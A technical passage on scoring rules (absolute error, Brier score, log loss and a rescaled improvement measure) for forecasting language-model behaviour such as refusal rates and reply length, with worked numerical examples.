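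A suitable score must be proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected result by giving the true probability. Absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome, is not proper. If a model refuses a prompt 30% of the time, a forecast of 30% has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a forecast of zero has a lower expected error of 0.30. The Brier score, which squares the distance, ranks the two forecasts correctly, at 0.21 and 0.30.

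Log loss is also proper, but it penalizes overconfidence much more. Suppose the model refuses a prompt 2% of the time and the predictor gives refusal a 0.1% chance. Compared with a forecast of 2%, the expected Brier score is only about 2% worse, while the expected log loss is about 42% worse. Log loss is the better choice when rare outcomes matter, but the total becomes infinite if the predictor even once gives zero probability to something that then happens.

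The best score to train a predictor on may differ from the score it is ultimately meant to predict. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained assessors to predict the size of other models' errors on tabular data, with no language models involved. Even when the target was squared error, it often helped to predict a version of the error that shrinks extreme values and then convert the prediction to squared error. They suggest that the most extreme errors are mostly random, so an assessor learns little from fitting them closely. Very long replies could cause the same problem for a predictor of reply length.

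A raw Brier score still depends on how often the outcome occurs. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore also report a rescaled version, the Winkler score, which is 0 for always forecasting the average success rate and 1 for perfect foresight. But perfect foresight is out of reach when replies are random, so resampling allows a fairer scale:

share of possible improvement = (constant forecast's score − predictor's score) / (constant forecast's score − floor)

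In the three-group example, the best predictor using surface features that don't distinguish safe from borderline prompts has a Brier score of 0.104. The constant forecast scores 0.165 and the floor is 0.068, so this predictor achieves 63% of the possible improvement over the constant forecast.

Repeated replies to the test prompts also make differences between predictors easier to detect. Comparing each forecast with the share of refusals among five replies, rather than with a single reply, lowers the floor from 0.068 to 0.014. The predictor with surface features then scores about 0.05, more than three times the floor instead of one and a half times.
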